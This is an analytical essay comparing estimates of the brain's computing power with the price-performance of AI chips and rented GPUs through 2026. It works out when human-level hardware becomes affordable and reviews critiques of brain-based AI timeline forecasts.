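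The newest estimate avoids the problem by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip doesn't score higher for doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Epoch AI divided the total performance, measured this way, of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the amount buyers spent on them. Performance per dollar grew 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, or tenfold in 5.8 years. The 90% interval is 36% to 66% a year, which corresponds to tenfold growth in 4.5 to 7.5 years. Three years is a short period, and growth was uneven, at only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. But the result is similar over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as fast,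 which is also a tenfold gain in performance per dollar in just under six years.

Performance per dollar has risen more slowly for complete machines than for chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the 16-bit performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year. Their performance per dollar therefore rose about 32% a year, enough to increase tenfold in a little over eight years.

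Data movement has improved even more slowly. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory, doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Launch prices doubled every five years, so bandwidth per dollar took about ten years to double. TEPS depend on moving data, so this is one more reason AI Impacts should not have expected their price to fall as fast as that of FLOP/s. The latest chips may be narrowing the gap. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that includes memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity alone grew 2.6-fold.

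These are all purchase prices, but rental prices rose in 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the hourly rate on a one-year contract for an H100, which came out in 2022, rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Demand from AI agents and from image and video generation had exceeded supply, and a steep rise in memory prices had made new servers more expensive, so some operators delayed buying them. By mid-October 2026, an index of transactions was at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

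Renters have also gained little by switching to newer chips. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that Ornn, a trading platform for computing, priced the H100 at $3.28 an hour and the B200 at $6.75 in September. The B200 is about 2.3 times as fast at 16-bit precision and cost 2.1 times as much, so a dollar of rent bought about a tenth more computing. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave a B200 price of $9.52 an hour. A buyer who pays $40,000 for a B200 and runs it for three years pays about $1.50 an hour, before the cost of electricity and the rest of the server.

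### The human-level hardware timeline

In December 2017 AI Impacts combined its brain estimate, hardware prices and price trends into one formula for T, the number of years until human-level hardware arrives:

T = log_R(H/C)

H is the price-performance that hardware needs to match the brain, C is its current price-performance, and R is the factor by which price-performance grows each year. H/C is the factor by which price-performance still has to grow, and the logarithm gives T, the number of years that takes at rate R. If H is smaller than C, hardware already exceeds the price-performance needed, and T is negative.

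- **H = 0.4 to 13 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar.** This is the TEPS-based brain estimate of 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, divided by AI Impacts' affordability threshold of $2.6 million.
- **C = 0.3 to 30 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per dollar.** This is the 2017 price range of $0.03 to $3 per billion FLOP/s, turned upside down.
- **R = 1.16 to 1.78.** The low value corresponds to the slowest recent trend, tenfold in about 16 years, and the high value to the older trend of tenfold in four.

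Counting from the end of 2017, the easiest target and the cheapest hardware give the earliest date, about 2004 (log₁.₁₆(0.4 × 10¹⁰ / 30 × 10⁹) = −14 years). The hardest target and the most expensive hardware give the latest, about 2059 (log₁.₁₆(13 × 10¹⁰ / 0.3 × 10⁹) = 41 years).

Both ends of the range use the slow growth rate, which makes the range as wide as possible. With the faster rate of R = 1.78, the same H and C give −3.5 to 10.5 years, so the latest date moves from 2059 to 2028. Other tenfold times give results in between.

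| Tenfold time | Earliest T | Latest T |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years (R = 1.78) | −3.5 years | 10.5 years |
| 5.8 years (Epoch, chips sold 2023 to 2025) | −5 years | 15 years |
| 8.2 years (Epoch, 470 GPUs) | −7 years | 22 years |
| 12 years (Passmark, 2017) | −11 years | 32 years |
| 15.5 years (R = 1.16) | −14 years | 41 years |

The unexplained gap between the prices on the 2015 and 2017 pages considerably widens the range of dates. C spans a factor of 100 because AI Impacts kept the old $3 as its upper limit in case the new price was wrong. At the slow growth rate, that factor of 100 accounts for 31 of the 55 years between the earliest and latest dates. With an upper limit of $0.30, the latest date would have been about 2043.

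The inputs are also unlikely to all be at their extremes at once, so AI Impacts ran the calculation again with a probability distribution for each input and got −14 to 22 years. When it replaced the TEPS-based figures with a very wide set of brain estimates, the range grew to −31 to 99 years. In these calculations, the chance that human-level hardware already existed was 20 to 40%. AI Impacts gave the narrower brain estimates 60% of the weight and the wider ones 40%. Its final estimate was a 30% chance that hardware had already reached human level, a 45% chance that it would do so by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would take longer. The group said it was not confident in these numbers, which have not changed since the page was last updated in May 2020.

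Current prices allow a partial check. A B200 at $40,000 delivers 5.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar at its 16-bit peak. That is 14 times the low end of H and a little under half the high end, so on AI Impacts' numbers hardware has passed most of the target range. Renters are worse off, because at $9.52 an hour each, $100 rents about ten B200s for an hour, and their combined peak of 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s is only just above the bottom of the TEPS-based brain range.

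However, this comparison makes the hardware look better than it is, because H rests on 64-bit FLOP/s and the B200's speed is for 16-bit arithmetic. Using the H100's 16-bit speed gives a higher brain estimate, and the B200 falls short of it by a factor of 3 to 90. With a tenfold improvement every 5.8 years, counting from 2025, that gap would close between 2028 and 2036.

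## What do Carlsmith's report and the critics say about these estimates?

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who worked at Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts for his 2020 report. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software.

Carlsmith was looking for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough to do what the brain does, not the smallest such number or the brain's "equivalent" in FLOP/s. He compares this to building a brick bridge with only one older bridge to study. If the old bridge is brick, the builder can count its bricks and know that many will be enough, though fewer might do. If it is steel, it has no clear "equivalent" in bricks, but the builder can still try to work out how many bricks would do the same job.

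### Counting operations per spike

In his own shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method. It adds up the arithmetic needed to model the signals that brain cells send each other. Whatever happens inside a cell affects the brain's performance only if it changes those signals, so a model can summarise the rest or leave it out. The sum starts with spikes arriving at synapses:

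10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes a second × 1 to 100 operations per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The first two factors are close to the ones AI Impacts multiplied to get TEPS. Carlsmith thought AI Impacts' range of 0.1 to 2 spikes a second was reasonable, but lowered the upper limit to 1 because spikes use a lot of energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie had calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Many older estimates assumed far higher rates, often around 100 a second.

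The third factor is the number of arithmetic operations needed to model a spike's effect on the receiving neuron. A spike raises or lowers that neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, which a program can model with one addition. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough. The upper figure of 100 operations covers the gradual rise and fall of a spike's effect over some milliseconds, for which another researcher had allowed 40 operations, and leaves a margin for unidentified complications.

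A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but the model may need to update each neuron a thousand times a second, while a synapse receives a spike about once a second or less. Carlsmith allowed 100 to 1 million FLOP/s for each of 10¹¹ neurons, which again gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The low figure is enough for the very simple units used in artificial neural networks, and the high one for the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the electric currents across a neuron's membrane. That model takes 120 operations every tenth of a millisecond.

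Carlsmith allowed up to 100 operations per spike for learning, which changes the strength of synapses. He added nothing for the brain's other signals, such as slowly diffusing chemicals and local electric fields, because he expected them to need comparatively little arithmetic.

Carlsmith started from one operation per spike, allowed a hundredfold margin, and then noted which models the margin would cover. The ranges for synapses, firing and learning are therefore roughly the same, mostly without being independent estimates that agree.

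The range could easily be too low. If a model had to update every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike arrived, even one operation per update would take 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. But the range could also be far too high, as Carlsmith showed by applying the method to a computer chip. Nvidia's V100 has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count one operation per transistor per cycle and get 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, when its real speed is about 10¹⁴. Neuroscientists have a similar problem with the brain, because they mostly don't know what task a given circuit performs. Carlsmith found the reasons to go lower more persuasive than the reasons to go higher.

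### Vision, heat and communication

Carlsmith's functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a program can already do and scales the program's computation up to the whole brain, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith shared Grace's worry that the retina does more than Moravec allowed for, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. The brain is from a thousand to a million times bigger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Over that range, Moravec's figure for the retina gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain. Neural networks trained to predict the retina's output give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰, though nobody has shown that they need to be so large.

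Carlsmith also estimated the whole brain's computation from the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. An efficient image classifier running ten times a second, about as fast as people recognise images, needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. His middle case assumes that truly human-level classification takes 100 times as much and uses 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain's capacity, which gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He called these inputs "very made-up".

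The limit method uses physics to estimate an upper bound on the brain's computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. An ordinary 8-bit operation erases at least eight bits, which limits a conventional computer with the brain's power and temperature to about 10²¹ FLOP/s. This limit doesn't strictly apply to the brain, because computation that erases almost no bits is possible in theory. But one spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the minimum heat for erasing a bit, so the brain is probably far below the limit.

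AI Impacts used the communication method. Carlsmith reported its TEPS-based figure of about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but said he had not vetted it and put little weight on it. He noted that the brain might have more relevant "edges" than synapses, and that the best balance between communication and arithmetic differs from task to task and may also differ between evolution and chip designers.

AI Impacts and Carlsmith count nearly the same number of spikes, so they disagree mainly about how much arithmetic each one requires. The supercomputers in AI Impacts' sample could do 500 to 600 floating-point operations for every edge they followed, while Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 per spike. His multiplier is uncertain but better, because it comes from models of what a synapse does and not from the design of supercomputers. Multiplying AI Impacts' spike count by Carlsmith's range gives 2 × 10¹³ to 6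 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

Christiano suggested another version of the argument to Carlsmith. He roughly estimated that the brain moves 10¹¹ bytes a second over short distances and 10⁹ over long ones. A V100 GPU moves 10¹² bytes a second to and from its memory and 3 × 10¹¹ to other chips. If the V100 moves more data than the brain, perhaps it also does at least as much arithmetic, in which case the brain does no more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Matching the brain's memory instead, at about a byte per synapse, takes 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together do 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Because the result depends so much on which resource is matched, the argument deserves little weight until somebody works out which one limits the brain.

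Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He described his numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations in a field without a consensus.

### What that much hardware costs

In 2020 a V100 cost about $10,000, or $0.38 an hour over three years of continuous use. Ten of them together do 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and cost about $4 an hour. A B200 bought for $40,000 does 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the same 16-bit precision. The table gives hourly costs at peak speed, and the purchase prices cover only the chips.

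| FLOP/s needed | V100s bought in 2020 | B200s bought at $40,000 | B200s rented, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | $0.04 | $0.01 | $0.04 |
| 10¹⁵ | $4 | $0.70 | $4 |
| 10¹⁷ | $380 | $68 | $420 |
| 10²¹ | $3.8 million | $680,000 | $4.2 million |

On Carlsmith's central figure, the arithmetic has been far cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker since at least 2020. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it is now cheaper than the worker for those who buy the hardware but not for those who rent it. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, it still costs thousands of times as much as the worker. Renters in late 2026 paid about as much per FLOP/s as V100 buyers did in 2020, though rent also covers the server, the electricity and the owner's profit. If 8-bit arithmetic is enough, as Carlsmith guessed, the B200 figures fall by about half.

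These prices leave out memory, which matters more than any of those adjustments. Carlsmith assumed that the computer had enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy, and warned against concluding from his FLOP/s figures alone that a particular machine would be sufficient. The researcher Eugene Izhikevich ran a brain simulation without the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the synapses, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's wiring at every time step.

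At one byte per synapse, storing the brain's synapses takes 100 to 1,000 terabytes of memory. A B200 GPU holds about 190 gigabytes, so this requires roughly 530 to 5,300 GPUs, at a total of $800 to $8,000 an hour. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a single B200 would have enough computing power for two brains.

The cost per brain would be much lower if many copies ran at once from the same stored synapses, as AI companies do when they serve many users from one copy of a model. At peak speed, 530 B200s can do enough arithmetic for about 1,200 copies, which brings the price back to about $0.70 an hour each. But a copy that learned on the job would need its own memory for the synapses it changed, and real programs run below peak speed because chips spend time waiting for data.

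### The case for higher numbers

The best evidence for a much higher figure comes from dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. They needed a network with seven layers, but a single hidden layer was enough when they removed the effects of one type of receptor from the simulation. Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network would take about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. A 2015 estimate in Carlsmith's survey also reached 10²¹ FLOP/s by counting computations in dendrites and other parts of the neuron.

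Carlsmith gave the Beniaguev result limited weight. The researchers themselves thought a smaller network might be enough, and they were predicting the exact timing of every spike, which the brain may not depend on. Predicting a system can also take more computing power than the system itself has, as when a supercomputer forecasts a hurricane.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) gave the result much more weight and put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. They argued that a synapse wouldn't need its hundreds of proteins if it only stored one number. They also objected that Carlsmith counted computation only when neurons fire, though neurons also do computation that results in not firing. Because neurons can fire about 100 times a second, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought this omission made his figure a hundred times too low.

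The second objection is partly mistaken, because Carlsmith's estimate for firing updates every neuron at every time step and counts by spikes only for synapses. Even if 10¹⁵ synapses each did 100 operations a second, the total would be 10¹⁷ operations a second, still within his range. The case for 10²⁰ therefore depends on how complicated single synapses and neurons are. The large number of proteins is weak evidence about that, since a cell also needs proteins to build and maintain synapses.

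Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human-level AI would cost about $1 million an hour to run on the hardware of the time. They gave a 16% chance that the cost would fall below $25 an hour by 2043, assuming researchers had found the necessary algorithms. At the B200's purchase price, 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s costs $68,000 to $680,000 an hour. If performance per dollar keeps growing tenfold every 5.8 years, the cost would fall to $25 an hour between about 2046 and 2052.

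Estimates for detailed brain emulation are far higher. The neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated in 2018 that simulating a human brain's molecules in real time would take 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith noticed that Sandberg and Bostrom's 10¹⁸ for a spiking network doesn't fit the method they used for their other figures. Multiplying 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 operations and 1,000 time steps a second gives 10¹⁹. With that correction, Grace's 2027 date for the spiking network becomes 2031.

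### Software and training

None of these estimates includes what it would take to find the right software. The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how hard that can be. It has 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations. According to Carlsmith, a shortage of FLOP/s did not seem to be the main obstacle.

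Training can also take far more computing than running the finished system. One image classifier in Carlsmith's report uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify an image and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. He concluded that enough hardware to run a brain-like system could exist while the hardware and data to train one remained far out of reach.

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, tried to turn this into a forecast of when somebody could afford to train such a system. Her 2020 model used several biological comparisons, or "anchors". The smallest was the computation a brain does while growing up, which is about 10²⁴ operations over 30 years at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Other anchors combined the size of a brain-like neural network with the amount of training data it would need, and the largest counted the computation done by all animals over evolutionary history. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders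 put the full range of the anchors at 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ operations.

They preferred the lifetime anchor, since people do learn from a lifetime's data, and the genome, at a few billion bits, is too small to pass on much of evolution's computation. But developers have already exceeded 10²⁴ operations. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 language model that was well short of human level, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Either training methods were much less efficient than a child's brain, or the brain does more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

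Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also pointed out that spending more money can't speed up some kinds of training. An AI learning to make soufflés, for example, has to wait as long as a person does for each one to bake. This is a serious obstacle for physical work but a much smaller one for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check thousands of attempts at once.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that AI will use computing so differently from brains or evolution that the amount they used is almost useless for estimating how much AI needs. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted that AI would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that he used Cotra's model to put rough bounds on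 AI's arrival date, not to pick a year, and mainly as a reason to doubt that the date was very far away.

Yudkowsky's argument works well against anyone who uses a brain estimate to predict a date, but much less well against Carlsmith. Carlsmith claimed only that a certain amount of computing would be enough with the right software, and he agreed that this is weak evidence about when anyone will write that software.

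### Did human-level hardware arrive uneventfully?

Events since 2015 allow a test of Grace's argument that if human-level hardware arrived uneventfully, this would show that AI needs much more than hardware. At the price she used, $10⁻¹³ per FLOP/s-hour, Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s cost $100 an hour. So on his estimate, human-level hardware arrived at about the time she was writing, and human-level AI did not follow in the next few years. That is fairly strong evidence against the view that somebody would soon find the right program once the hardware was cheap enough.

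But AI did progress over the decade as a whole. In 2020, Carlsmith gave three examples of tasks a brain can do, and AI systems can now do at least two of them: writing code to solve a complex software problem within an hour, and solving new problems from the Putnam, a difficult American mathematics competition. Developers achieved this by using far more computing for training and by improving their methods. One would expect a delay of about ten years if the hardware for training, rather than the hardware for running a finished system, was the constraint.

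Whether there was a delay also depends on the brain estimate. If the brain needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, there was hardly any, because that much arithmetic is only now falling to around $100 an hour, just as AI is taking over a good deal of skilled work. That would fit the view that hardware determines how fast AI advances. If the brain needs 10²¹, AI has learned to do this work while brain-level hardware is still thousands of times too expensive, as it did earlier with chess.
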